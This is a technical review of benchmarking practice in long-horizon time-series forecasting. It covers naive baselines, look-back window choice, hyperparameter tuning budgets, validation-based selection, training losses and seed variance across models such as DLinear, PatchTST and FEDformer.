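On the seven periodic datasets, the fitted maps beat the seasonal naive forecast by 21 to 68%. The smallest margins come from smaller maps that fold the series by its period. The fitted maps do learn more than the last cycle, but much of their margin could come from plain averaging. Suppose each reading is a fixed daily pattern plus independent noise of variance v. Copying yesterday's reading also copies its noise, so the expected squared error is 2v. Averaging the same hour over the past 30 days lowers the expected squared error to v(1 + 1/30), a 48% reduction. The linear map's margin is below 48% in 11 of the 14 periodic rows. Real series drift, so a 30-day average would do worse than this, but it would be a useful row to add because it also needs no training.

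Repeating the last value is a weak baseline for strongly cyclical data. On Electricity, its error is four to five times that of the seasonal naive forecast, so almost any model looks good by comparison. On Weather at 96 steps, repeating the last value gives the lower error, perhaps because the horizon is only 16 hours and current conditions are a better guide than yesterday's. A results table should therefore include both naive forecasts.

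In the 2022 comparison by Zeng and colleagues, even the weaker reference, the last-value forecast, had a lower squared error than the early Transformers Informer, LogTrans and Pyraformer at every horizon on ETTh2, ETTm2 and Weather. On ETTh2 at 96 steps, its error was 0.432, compared with 3.755 for Informer.

### Daily or weekly copies on Traffic

Traffic has a daily and a weekly cycle. A daily naive forecast made on a Sunday night predicts Sunday traffic for every day that follows. If one 96-hour forecast starts at midnight after each day of the week, the seven forecasts cover 28 days, and 14 of those days (50%) get a weekend pattern in place of a weekday one or the reverse. With 30-day forecasts, the share falls to 41%. This may be why Traffic is the only dataset in the table on which the seasonal naive error falls as the horizon grows, from 1.217 to 1.185.

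Both scores are above 1, so a constant forecast of the training mean might have done better. A naive forecast with a weekly cycle (w = 168) copies Mondays onto Mondays and would probably be much harder to beat, but Ait Yahia and colleagues report only the daily version. Their linear map had 720 hours of history, which includes four complete weeks, so part of its 62 to 68% margin on Traffic comes from telling weekdays from weekends. The weekly forecast needs a look-back of at least 168 hours. If the models in a comparison get only 96 hours, the table should make clear that the naive forecast had more history.

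### Exchange as a near-random walk

Exchange is the only dataset on which repeating the last value gives the lowest error. The linear map's error was 4% higher than that of the last-value forecast at 96 steps and 13% higher at 720. A folded map had even higher errors, 0.105 at 96 steps and 0.968 at 720.

A random walk would produce this result. In a random walk, each day's value is the previous value plus an unpredictable change:

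y_{t+1} = y_t + ε_{t+1}

where the changes ε are independent, with mean zero and variance s². The value h days ahead is today's value plus h such changes. Since their expected sum is zero, the last value has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast, and a longer history can't improve on it. A model that has to estimate its weights can only match it or do worse on average.

The expected squared error at step h is hs², so the average over a horizon of H steps is

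(s² / H) · (1 + 2 + … + H) = s²(H + 1) / 2

Going from 96 to 720 steps should therefore multiply the score by 721/97, or about 7.4. The next table compares the 96-step score, scaled up in this way, with the squared errors that Zeng and colleagues reported. FEDformer was the best of their five Transformers on this dataset.

| Horizon | Random-walk prediction | Last value | DLinear | Plain linear | NLinear | FEDformer |
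|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.081 (starting point) | **0.081** | **0.081** | 0.082 | 0.089 | 0.148 |
| 192 | 0.161 | 0.167 | **0.157** | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.271 |
| 336 | 0.281 | **0.305** | **0.305** | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.460 |
| 720 | 0.602 | 0.823 | **0.643** | 0.964 | 1.033 | 1.195 |

The last-value errors stay close to the prediction up to 336 steps, but at 720 the growth factor is about 10. A steady drift of only about 3% of s per day would be enough to explain this, because a drift of d per day adds d²h² to the squared error at step h, and d²h² grows much faster with h than hs² does. An estimate of this drift from 720 days of history has a standard error of 3.7% of s, which is larger than the drift itself, so a forecaster could hardly use it.

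Chance could also explain the gap, since 1,517 test days contain only two non-overlapping stretches of 720 days. It is also unclear which years the test days come from. Zeng and colleagues date the series from 1990 to 2016, while *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) plots it with dates that end in 2010 and a test period that starts in August 2006. If the plotted dates are right, the test covers the 2008 financial crisis.

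Repeating the last value beat all five Transformers at every horizon. FEDformer came closest, but repeating the last value still had 45% less error at 96 steps and 31% less at 720. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the networks overfitted to sudden changes in the training data, but another of their tests points to a more basic problem. Shuffling the order of the input values raised the plain linear model's error on Exchange by 27% on average, but changed FEDformer's by less than 0.1%. In a random walk, the only useful fact about the past is which value came last, and a network with the same error after shuffling can't be using that fact.

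### Why DLinear beat the last value in 2022

DLinear beat the last-value forecast at 720 steps, where its score of 0.643 was 22% lower. This seems to contradict the 2026 result for the linear map, but DLinear only tied with the last value at 96 and 336 steps, and its absolute error was higher at every horizon except 720.

A plain linear layer can express every rule that DLinear can, yet it scored 0.964 in the same table, so the difference must come from training rather than DLinear's design. Zeng and colleagues also report 0.763 for the plain layer at this horizon with a look-back of 96 steps, and an average of 0.806 over five runs in the shuffling test. The plain layer's scores thus span 0.20, which is more than DLinear's lead of 0.18 over repeating the last value.

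The two protocols differed in several ways that could matter:

- Zeng's team trained by gradient descent, which can stop before the weights have fully fitted the noise. Ait Yahia and colleagues solved for the best-fitting weights directly, with a penalty on large weights that they chose on validation data.
- The 2026 map subtracts each window's mean, so it can't learn to pull forecasts towards the training average. DLinear can, and would gain if the test-period rates happened to move that way. The plain layer could do so too and still scored 0.964, so this is at best part of the explanation.
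- The look-back was 336 steps in 2022 and 720 in 2026. More history probably didn't help, because Zeng's team saw no gain from longer windows on Exchange.

Validation error also predicts test error poorly here. When Ait Yahia's team tried a wider range of penalties, selecting on the validation period led to stronger ones, and the linear map's test error at 720 steps rose from 0.916 to 1.10. Settings that happen to suit the test period could lower the error by as much.

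The two last-value scores differ (0.823 and 0.810) even though the method involves no training, so the data, the scaling or the test windows must have differed. The drop-last fault could plausibly be the cause. With a batch size of 32, it removes 30 windows, and an average error of about 0.48 on those windows would account for the difference. But a 1.6% discrepancy is far too small to explain DLinear's lead. Most likely, DLinear's training happened to suit one stretch of currency history.

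### What economists have found about exchange rates

Economists had the same difficulty four decades ago. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, forecast the dollar's rate against the pound, the mark and the yen, along with a trade-weighted average, at horizons of one to twelve months. They re-estimated every model each month on the data available by then. No model reliably beat a random walk, which forecasts the last value, even though they gave the economic models the actual future values of variables such as interest rates and money supplies. Six methods that use only a rate's own past, the closest match to the benchmark task, also generally failed to improve on the last value, as did a random walk with drift.

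Later replies qualify this result, but their gains all depend on economic data that the Exchange dataset doesn't contain, so they offer little help to a model trained on it. Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, found that models forecast better when estimated on many countries together and used at long horizons. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, fitted monthly changes in the dollar since 1999 using real interest rates, expected inflation, the US trade balance, and measures of global risk and liquidity. Their model explained 25 to 40% of the variance for seven currencies, and it beat the random walk out of sample in recent decades but not in earlier ones. They credit the improvement to central banks' adoption of inflation targets.

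Predictability also depends on the kind of exchange rate. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, found that rates between two currencies behave like random walks, while indices against a basket of currencies were partly forecastable in up to half of countries. It also warns that if a daily rate is a random walk, using this month's average to forecast next month's gives an unnecessarily large error. Using the rate on the last day of the month instead cuts the mean squared error by 44%. A model can therefore beat a naive forecast based on the monthly average without any ability to predict the rate.

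Beating the no-change forecast remains difficult with machine learning. The models in *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) explained 84 to 92% of the variance in the rate's level, yet none beat the no-change forecast. Such figures are easy to reach because the level moves slowly and stays close to its recent values. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), four kinds of decision-tree ensemble also failed to beat a random walk on the Canadian dollar. There are exceptions, such as *Neural ARFIMA model for forecasting BRIC exchange rates with long memory* (2025), which reports gains for Brazil, Russia, India and China from a hybrid model with outside variables. In the same tests, however, standard deep learning models did worse than statistical ones.

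The broadest recent evidence is the US Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026), which summarises a benchmark by Jeremiah Bejarano and six co-authors. They ran 12 methods on 25 financial datasets, forecasting each series using only its own past. Their R² measures improvement over the historical average, so zero means no improvement. The table gives the median R² for each family of methods.

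| Data | Classical statistical | Hybrid | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset returns | −0.038 | −0.025 | −0.029 |
| Basis spreads | 0.569 | 0.621 | 0.624 |

Asset returns are changes in price, so forecasting the historical average return corresponds to treating the price as a random walk with drift. The accompanying paper, *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*, calls returns "near unforecastable" for every family. Basis spreads, the gaps between closely related prices, have recurring patterns such as funding pressure at the end of each quarter, so neural networks can be useful on financial data with a repeating structure. Large-scale pretraining doesn't seem to make returns forecastable either, since *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026), a preregistered test, found no skill beyond simple controls.

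### What a bold score on Exchange can mean

If a table has no last-value row, the bold score may belong to a model that is worse than repeating the last value. On Exchange at 96 steps, FEDformer would have had the bold score among the five Transformers of the 2022 comparison, with an error of 0.148, nearly twice that of the last-value forecast. A low error on Exchange doesn't show that a model is good, because the dataset has the lowest naive score of the eight at this horizon.

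If the bold score is close to the last-value score, the model has probably learned to copy the last value, which is the right behaviour but not evidence of a better architecture. If it is clearly lower, as DLinear's was at 720 steps, the model's forecasts leaned in the direction a few currencies then moved. That could be skill, but two separate 720-day periods are too few to distinguish skill from luck. A convincing claim of skill would need the model to beat the last value on both error measures, across repeated training runs and in several other test periods. Success on Electricity or Traffic wouldn't support the claim. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026) advises against carrying results from one domain to another, because properties such as seasonality and signal-to-noise ratio largely determine how well a model does.

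Still, few results tables include a naive forecast. Saqur and colleagues observe that papers continue to apply new Transformers and billion-parameter models to these datasets with almost no proper comparison against naive or classical forecasts. Ait Yahia and colleagues found that papers on these benchmarks almost never report the seasonal naive forecast, and *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) describes a similar neglect of reference models in work on pretrained forecasters.

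Papers probably leave out naive forecasts partly from habit, since researchers copy baseline scores from earlier tables, which seldom have a naive row. The last-value row of 2022 may also have looked pointless because its errors were above 2.7 on Traffic, where a weekly copy would have been a fairer test. Researchers also have little incentive to add a row that could beat their proposed model on one dataset and shrink its apparent gains on the others. Saqur and colleagues want the field to require simple baselines in every deep learning submission. For these eight datasets, that could mean a last-value forecast on all of them, a daily copy on the seven periodic sets and a weekly copy on Electricity and Traffic, all scored by the same code as the models.

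## Choosing the look-back window and tuning each model

Traffic repeats weekly, so a model that receives only the last 96 hours has no reading from the same day a week earlier. CycleNet-Linear subtracts a learned average cycle from the window, forecasts the rest with one linear layer and adds the cycle back. With the same architecture, its average MSE on Traffic falls from 0.486 with a look-back of 96 hours to 0.406 with 720, a larger difference than most that papers present as progress.

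### How much the window matters

The table gives the average MSE over the four horizons for three models at several look-back lengths. Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged the CycleNet scores from released logs of five training runs and took the SparseTSF scores from that model's paper. The PatchTST rows average the scores that Nie and colleagues list by horizon. The code behind the SparseTSF rows, and probably the PatchTST rows, had the drop-last fault, so the figures are best compared along a row, not down a column.

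| Dataset | Model | L = 96 | L = 192 | L = 336 | L = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | CycleNet-Linear | 0.486 | – | 0.421 | **0.406** |
| Traffic | SparseTSF | 0.635 | 0.467 | 0.429 | **0.405** |
| Traffic | PatchTST | 0.488 | 0.420 | 0.396 | **0.395** |
| Electricity | CycleNet-Linear | 0.170 | – | 0.158 | **0.157** |
| Electricity | SparseTSF | 0.222 | 0.183 | 0.171 | **0.163** |
| Electricity | PatchTST | 0.196 | 0.167 | 0.162 | **0.159** |
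| Weather | CycleNet-Linear | 0.255 | – | 0.242 | **0.238** |
| Weather | PatchTST | 0.258 | 0.238 | 0.230 | **0.221** |
| ETTh1 | CycleNet-Linear | 0.433 | – | **0.416** | 0.430 |
| ETTh1 | SparseTSF | 0.428 | 0.413 | 0.404 | **0.394** |
| ETTh1 | PatchTST | 0.451 | 0.428 | **0.417** | 0.423 |

On Traffic, SparseTSF and PatchTST each get about 73% of their total improvement from the first increase in window length, from 96 to 192 hours, which makes the window long enough to cover a whole week. A 96-hour window hurts CycleNet less than SparseTSF, perhaps because CycleNet's code also supplies each window's position in the cycle.

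A longer window also gives a Transformer more tokens, so the gain could come from extra computation. Nie and colleagues checked this on Traffic at a horizon of 96, using their model without patches. With the last 96 hours as 96 tokens, its MSE was 0.518. They then took a 380-hour window and kept only every fourth value plus the last one, which again gave 96 tokens, and the MSE fell to 0.447. The older readings therefore helped without adding tokens.

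Comparing the effect of L with that of architecture requires several models run at the same L. Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce a comparison of this kind that PhaseFormer's developers ran at L = 720. It covers PhaseFormer, which is a small period-folding model, along with TimeBase, SparseTSF, FITS, PatchTST and iTransformer.

| Dataset | CycleNet's gain from its best L over L = 96 | Gap between best and worst of six models at L = 720 |
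|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.080 | 0.032 |
| ETTm1 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Electricity | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Weather | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| ETTh1 | 0.017 | 0.050 |

On three of the five datasets, changing the look-back window L changed a single model's score more than switching models did. On ETTh1, the gap between models was larger than the effect of L, but iTransformer accounts for most of that gap. The other five models' scores are within 0.017 of each other.

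A longer look-back window does not always reduce error. On ETTh2, PatchTST's average error falls from 0.366 at L = 96 to 0.331 at L = 336, then rises to 0.349 at L = 720. On the small influenza set at a horizon of 24 weeks, its error is 1.281 with 48 weeks of history and 1.522 with 104, the length used in the PatchTST paper's main table. A longer window leaves fewer training examples and, in a linear model, adds weights. A plain linear layer that predicts 96 steps has 9,312 parameters at L = 96 and 69,216 at L = 720. Older Transformers seldom benefit from the extra history. Nie and colleagues describe them as prone to overfitting on long windows, whereas DLinear tends to underfit on short ones.

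### Three ways to set L

Many papers use the same look-back window L for every model, usually 96 steps. All models then have the same information, the runs need little compute, and authors can copy scores from earlier papers that used the same window. But a 96-step window favours the older Transformers and models that draw on other channels, and it handicaps linear models and PatchTST.

Fixing a longer window for every model changes which models have an advantage but doesn't remove it. *Learning to Difference* (Laglil, Hlal and colleagues, 2026) uses L = 720 for every model in its main table and reports shorter windows in an appendix. In the main table, FEDformer's MSE on ETTm2 at a horizon of 96 is 0.339. It is 0.180 in the table by Nie and colleagues, who kept FEDformer's best result from six look-back lengths. PatchTST scores about 0.165 in both tables. Differences in code and training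 may explain some of FEDformer's higher error, but a reader who saw only the 2026 table would think FEDformer much worse than it is.

A second practice is to run each model at its published L. This follows the designers' advice and matches what a user would get by downloading the code. However, it mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the window length, as in the 2022 paper by Zeng and colleagues, where the linear models had longer windows than most of the Transformers. A published L may also be little more than habit, since many designers used 96 because everyone else did. The practice is easier to defend when the question is how much computation a finished system needs to run. In *STeP-TS*, Raum, Hoffmann and Bödecker (2026) plot accuracy against computation with each model at its published configuration, and print the look-back lengths in the legend.

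The remaining option is to treat L as a hyperparameter and tune it for each model and dataset. This gives no architecture a built-in advantage and comes closest to what a forecaster would do in practice. However, it requires many more training runs, and the scores no longer separate how well a model uses history from how much history it received. Ait Yahia and colleagues recommend reporting scores both at a common L, such as 720, and at each model's best L out of 96, 336 and 720. That seems the right compromise, because the first set compares models given the same amount of history and the second compares them at their best tested settings.

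Tuning L only for one's own model is indefensible. Abdelmalak and colleagues give the example of IRPA, a method for very long windows, whose developers varied L for their model but kept it at 96 for the baselines.

### Tuned and untuned baselines

The look-back window L is only one of the settings that can put a baseline at a disadvantage. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared published results for DLinear on Weather at a horizon of 96. Papers that used uniform settings for all models report an MSE of 0.195 or 0.196, while papers that tuned DLinear report 0.176. When Brigato and colleagues ran DLinear themselves, the MSE was 0.198 with the uniform settings and 0.168 after a hyperparameter search, a 15% reduction.

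Nie and colleagues report that PatchTST scores 0.152 in the same cell with 336 steps of history. DLinear would be 0.044 behind in a paper that copied its untuned score of 0.196, but its best tuned score is only 0.016 behind. The searches covered L along with other settings such as the learning rate, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the window. Brigato and colleagues do point out that the uniform L of 96 is below the 336 steps that DLinear's developers named as the minimum to avoid underfitting.

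Tuning can also change which model leads. In the Time-Series-Library's benchmark, as Brigato and colleagues summarise it, iTransformer ranks first under uniform settings with an average MSE of 0.342, and PatchTST ranks third with 0.373. When each model is tuned separately, PatchTST ranks first with 0.305 and iTransformer third with 0.317. PatchTST's error falls by 18% and iTransformer's by 7%.

### The Hildesheim study

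Abdelmalak and colleagues, at the University of Hildesheim, ran the comparison with the look-back window L tuned for every model. To test whether models gain from information in other channels, they also compared two versions of each of four models, one channel-dependent and one channel-independent. For the independent versions, they removed the channel layers from TSMixer, which alternates layers over time and over channels, and the channel mixing from TimeMixer. They also removed the second stage of Crossformer, a Transformer that attends first across time and then across channels. PatchTST is already channel-independent, so they made a dependent version in which attention covers all patches of all channels together. DLinear and iTransformer each appear in one version.

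For each model, dataset and horizon, the researchers ran 20 tuning trials and kept the settings with the lowest validation MSE. The look-back window L could be 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720. They then trained the chosen settings with five seeds and scored every test window. The table gives each model's average rank among the ten versions, on seven standard datasets and on six simulated ones.

| Model | Standard data, channel-independent | Standard data, channel-dependent | Simulated data, channel-independent | Simulated data, channel-dependent |
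|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | **2.14** | 5.43 | 5.17 | 5.67 |
| TSMixer | 2.71 | 5.00 | 8.83 | 7.50 |
| TimeMixer | 5.29 | 6.57 | 5.50 | 3.30 |
| DLinear | 5.43 | – | 9.83 | – |
| iTransformer | – | 5.86 | – | 5.17 |
| Crossformer | 7.29 | 8.14 | 2.50 | **1.50** |

On the standard data, PatchTST has the best average rank, and the channel-independent version of a model beat the channel-dependent version in 21 of 28 comparisons. Three of the 28, all on Traffic, were decided because one version ran out of memory. Without those three, the channel-independent version still won 20 of 25.

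Channel-independent models usually did best with windows of 336 or 720 steps, and with 96 in only 11% of cases. Channel-dependent models did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases, a mild tendency, since picking at random from the five lengths would give 40%. Abdelmalak and colleagues suggest that a model without access to other channels needs more of each channel's own past to compensate. They also found that windows of about 96 steps tended to work best on hourly ETT data, except at the longest horizon. This fits poorly with the sweeps above, where all three models did better on ETTh1 with 336 steps or more. With 20 trials for five lengths, each length gets about four on average, so a lucky learning rate could easily decide which one comes out best.

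PatchTST comes first on three of the study's datasets, but its scores on two of them, Electricity and Traffic, are copied from the TimeMixer paper and so were produced without the 20 trials or the corrected test code. PatchTST's Traffic scores are also identical to TimeMixer's at all four horizons, which looks like a copying error.

DLinear's MSE on Weather is 0.374 at 96 steps, which is higher than its 0.316 at 720 steps and more than twice the 0.168 that Brigato and colleagues got with a tuned DLinear. Using their score instead would move DLinear from ninth place on Weather to fourth.

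For iTransformer and TimeMixer, the averages in the main table don't match the scores by horizon in the appendix. iTransformer's average on Electricity is 0.220 in the main table, but its four scores for that dataset in the appendix are all 0.196 or lower. PatchTST still ranks first when the averages are recomputed from the appendix, but its lead over TSMixer shrinks from 0.57 of a rank to about 0.2.

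### When other channels help

The six simulated datasets come from systems of ordinary differential equations (ODEs), which specify how fast each variable changes given the current values of all of them. One is a double pendulum, in which the angle of each arm affects the acceleration of the other. Abdelmalak and colleagues generated 60,000 steps of each system. The ranking nearly reverses on these data. The channel-dependent versions won 18 of 24 comparisons, Crossformer went from last to first, and DLinear came last on five of the six datasets. DLinear's error was 45 to 118% higher than Crossformer's.

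The channel-independent Crossformer, which forecasts each variable from that variable's own past, has the second-best average rank. On the cell-cycle system, its error is 0.429, against 0.428 for the channel-dependent version and 0.935 for DLinear. Most of DLinear's extra error must therefore come from something other than ignoring the other channels, probably its linearity, because the systems are chaotic.

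Instance normalisation also matters. The original Crossformer has none, and the researchers tested adding it. At a horizon of 96 on a pair of coupled Lorenz systems (a standard model of chaos), normalisation raised the channel-dependent version's error from 0.276 to 0.453. Removing access to other channels raised it less, to 0.372. On ETTh2, by contrast, normalisation lowered the error from 0.537 to 0.322. Part of Crossformer's poor rank on the standard data therefore comes from its lack of instance normalisation, which the 20 trials did not vary.

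The researchers also measured how strongly the channels are connected, using a Granger-causality test. The test fits two linear regressions. One predicts a channel from its own last p values, and the other adds the last p values of a second channel. If SSR is the sum of squared residuals, N the number of observations and k the number of coefficients in the larger regression, the test statistic is

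F = [(SSR_own − SSR_both) / p] / [SSR_both / (N − k)]

F is close to 1 if the second channel adds nothing, and grows as it adds more. The table shows the percentage of channel pairs in which the second channel helped significantly at the 5% level.

| Lags (p) | Standard data: mean F | Share of pairs | ODE data: mean F | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.46 | 61% | 335.21 | 73% |
| 96 | 1.40 | 45% | 88.50 | 68% |
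| 192 | 1.23 | 27% | 35.29 | 63% |

On the standard datasets, using other channels improves forecasts less as the look-back window grows. That would explain why channel-independent models with long windows do well there.

The contrast between the two groups is weaker than the means suggest. Two Lorenz systems, with F values of 1,379 and 579 at 30 lags, account for nearly all of the ODE average. Two other systems, Hopfield (2.86) and Blinking Rotlet (3.98), score below Electricity (4.34) and Traffic (4.71). Yet the channel-dependent version won for all four models on Hopfield and for none on Electricity, so the F value is a poor guide to which version to use. One reason may be that the test fits linear regressions to pairs of channels, whereas the systems are non-linear. The test also used only the first 1,000 steps of each series, which is one week of the Weather data, and a sample of 20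 channels for Electricity and Traffic. Abdelmalak and colleagues call the test a proxy for dependence and do not take it as evidence of physical causation.

The choice of systems also biases the result towards channel-dependent models, because the chosen systems are hard to forecast from a single channel. The simulations show that a ranking on the standard datasets can fail badly elsewhere, but they are less useful for choosing a model for noisy road-sensor data.

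### Equal tuning budgets

To compare models fairly, researchers usually tune each one with the same number of trials, where a trial is one training run with one combination of settings. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for six models on ETTh1, Weather and Electricity in *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models*. They fixed both L and the horizon at 96, ran 20 trials per model on each dataset and selected settings by validation loss.

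Although the models had equal tuning budgets, they completed different numbers of trials. On Electricity, which has 321 channels, 85% of TimeMixer's trials ran out of memory, compared with 40% for PatchTST and 10% for Autoformer. Only about three of TimeMixer's trials finished. TimeMixer had the lowest error of the six models on ETTh1, where most of its trials finished, but ranked fifth on Electricity with an error of 0.175. Three trials are too few to tell whether the model is weak on Electricity or needed more tuning.

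Even without crashes, 20 trials search the settings of a simple model more thoroughly than those of a complex one. In the Hildesheim study, the search for DLinear covered two settings, the learning rate and L, while the search for PatchTST covered nine, including the number of layers and the patch length. The nine settings in the search by Xu and colleagues allow about 1.5 million combinations. Giving every model the same number of trials therefore favours simple models, and so would giving them the same number of computing hours, since small models also train faster. A plot of the best validation error against the number of trials would show whether a model was still improving when its search ended.

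Brigato and colleagues used 40 trials per search, stopped unpromising ones early, and capped TimeMixer's size in advance because it uses a lot of memory. They argue that the cap did little harm, since the settings TimeMixer's developers had found were all below it. Capping a model's size is better than letting runs crash, provided the paper reports the cap.

### Selecting on validation data

The choice among trials must be based on validation error. Picking the look-back window L with the lowest test error gives a score that relies on information no forecaster would have, because the test period represents the future.

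The error grows with the number of settings tried and the noise in the scores. Suppose six look-back lengths are equally good, and their test scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. The lowest of the six will on average be 1.27 standard deviations, or about 0.006, below the true value. A gain of that size would give a model the best score in many tables. Models with unstable training gain most because their scores vary more.

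Nie and colleagues appear to have used test scores to choose the look-back windows for some of their baselines. They reran FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer at six look-back lengths and kept "the best one from those six results" for every dataset and horizon, without mentioning validation data. This favours the baselines, and their own model, PatchTST, still had lower errors overall, so the procedure is a conservative test of PatchTST's lead. However, the resulting baseline scores shouldn't be reused in other papers as if they were ordinary results. The scores for the other baselines in the same table, including DLinear, came from Zeng and colleagues and didn't go through this selection.

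PatchTST itself appears in two fixed versions, with L = 336 and L = 512. Each is a legitimate entry, but a reader who takes the lower score in each row is again selecting on test data.

It is less clear whether TFB, the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, selects settings on validation or test error. Its protocol for the longer datasets tries look-backs of 96, 336 and 512. According to Brigato and colleagues, it runs up to eight sets of hyperparameters per method and keeps the best result, but they don't specify which error decides the best. If it is test error, all methods in TFB share the bias, though not equally, and their reported errors are too low to compare with those of a paper that selected on validation data. This is worth checking in TFB's scripts before using its scores as baselines.

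BasicTS+, another large benchmark, has a related problem. According to Brigato and colleagues, its developers tuned each model until it did at least as well as in its original paper. This means they compared test scores with published ones during tuning.

Relying on validation error can lead to a worse test score, as it did for Ait Yahia and colleagues with the linear map on Exchange. The worse score is still the fair one to report, because a forecaster who had to commit at the end of the validation period would have made the same mistake.

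### The training loss

Two models with the same L and the same budget can still be trained to minimise different losses. Suppose a standardised reading is 0 in seven of ten similar situations and 1 in the other three. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the mean, 0.3, and one trained on absolute error learns to forecast the median, 0.

| Trained on | Forecast | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
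| Squared error | 0.3 | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Both models have learned the same facts about the data, yet each wins on the measure it was trained for.

Raum and colleagues trained STeP-TS, their one-layer convolutional model, on absolute error and compared it with ModernTCN, a larger convolutional network. On Electricity, STeP-TS has the lower MAE (0.247 against 0.253) but the higher MSE (0.160 against 0.156). ETTm1 shows the same pattern, with an MAE of 0.369 against 0.381 and an MSE of 0.353 against 0.351. If ModernTCN was trained on squared error, as most of these models are, the difference in loss alone could explain why each model wins on one metric. Raum and colleagues state their loss, so a reader can allow for it. In the table of three unnamed methods from 2025, training B on absolute error would be expected to produce the split between methods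 A and B on ETTm1, but the table doesn't list the losses.

A comparison should train all models on the same loss, or train each model twice and report MSE from the version trained on squared error and MAE from the version trained on absolute error. If a new model is trained on absolute error, its lower MAE shouldn't count as an improvement until the baselines have been trained that way too.

### A procedure

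The following steps would avoid the problems above at a bearable cost.

1. **Search space.** Let L be 96, 192, 336 or 720 for every model, with shorter values for influenza. At least one value must cover the longest known cycle, which rules out a search limited to 96 on Traffic and Electricity. Include the learning rate, the model size and dropout where the model has them, and make instance normalisation an option for every model. Use one training loss throughout. Cap model and batch sizes so that every combination fits in memory.
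2. **Budget.** Give each model the same number of completed trials, and replace any that crash. Splitting the trials evenly over the four values of L, for example ten for each, stops the search from dropping a length after one bad learning rate. With five models, eight datasets and four horizons, 40 trials per search come to 6,400 training runs. Tuning at one horizon and reusing the settings at the other three cuts this to 1,600, but L may then be too short for the longest horizon, where Abdelmalak and colleagues found a shift towards longer windows.
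3. **Selection.** Choose the settings with the lowest validation error, on a measure fixed in advance. Then train the chosen settings again with several seeds, and only then compute test scores. If a test score looks wrong, like DLinear's 0.374 on Weather, look for a fault in the code or the training run. Extending the search for that model alone would be another way of tuning on the test set.
4. **Reporting.** Next to the scores at each model's chosen L, show a second table with all models at one common L. State the search space, the number of completed trials, the selection rule and the training loss. For copied scores, add the L and the tuning behind them if the original paper states them.

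Someone who can't run the full search should at least tune L and the learning rate for the strongest baseline. The Hildesheim search covered only these two settings for DLinear, which trains quickly.

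## Repeating runs and measuring the noise

Training the same model twice on the same data and settings usually gives two different test scores. Where first and second place are 0.001 or 0.002 apart, this difference can be larger than the gap between the two models. Researchers can measure it by training each model several times, though many do so only partly or not at all. Repeated training also captures only some of the uncertainty in a score.

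### What a seed changes

A seed sets the starting point of the random-number generator. In a typical forecaster, it determines the initial weights, the order in which training windows enter the batches, and which units dropout disables at each training step to limit overfitting. In FEDformer, it also determines which frequency components the attention uses. Changing the seed does not change the data, the split, the hyperparameters or the test windows.

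Naive forecasts and the linear map that Ait Yahia and colleagues solved for directly have no random seed, so their scores don't vary between runs. DLinear's scores do vary, because its developers trained it by gradient descent. But a linear model's squared error has no local minima worse than the best one, so runs from different starting weights end up with similar errors unless training stops early. A deep network's error has many local minima, and its runs can end in different ones.

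Two architectures given the same seed still start from unrelated weights, because they use different numbers of random values. Shared seeds help mainly when two versions of a model have identical layers and differ in something like the loss. Even then, the same seed can produce slightly different scores on another graphics card, where additions may run in a different order and round differently.

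### How many runs researchers do

Some papers use a single seed taken from shared code. *AROpt* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) presents a training method that lets a short-horizon model forecast further by feeding its own predictions back in. It takes its random seed and model settings from iTransformer's public code, and its baseline scores from the iTransformer paper. Copied scores usually come without a spread, so a reader can't tell how much of an improvement is due to luck in the new result or the baseline.

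Other papers repeat runs on only a few datasets. In *ORANGETREE*, Tang, Lai and colleagues (2026) introduce a forecaster that combines time steps in a tree of linear layers, so that one model can handle several look-back lengths and horizons. They used one fixed seed for nearly everything, then repeated the main experiment with five seeds on three of their six datasets. They reported no spread for the baselines in that check.

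Researchers commonly run each experiment three times. In *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective*, Tian, Jin and colleagues (2026) did so and reported the spread for their own method, TimeFT, and three competing methods. Brigato and colleagues trained each tuned model with three seeds and reported both the mean and the best run, which makes their tables more informative than most. The Hildesheim study used five seeds.

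A researcher who tries ten design changes on one fixed seed during development and keeps the best will tend to keep changes that happen to suit that seed. OrangeTree's main table gives an MSE of 0.428 on ETTh1, while its five-seed mean is 0.432. The 0.004 difference could easily be due to chance, but it is two thirds of the model's lead over the best baseline in the five-seed check.

### Measured spreads

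The table shows the five-seed results of Tang and colleagues, averaged over the four horizons with a look-back of 96.

| Dataset | OrangeTree, mean MSE | Standard deviation | Best baseline | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.432 | 0.008 | 0.438 | 0.006 |
| ETTm1 | 0.366 | 0.001 | 0.377 | 0.011 |
| Weather | 0.234 | 0.001 | 0.242 | 0.008 |

The lead is 11 standard deviations on ETTm1 and 8 on Weather, so seed luck is very unlikely to explain it. On ETTh1 the lead is 0.006, which is less than one standard deviation. Tang and colleagues correctly point out that their average there is still below the baselines. But if the baseline's 0.438 is a single run with a similar spread, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009, so the lead could easily be chance.

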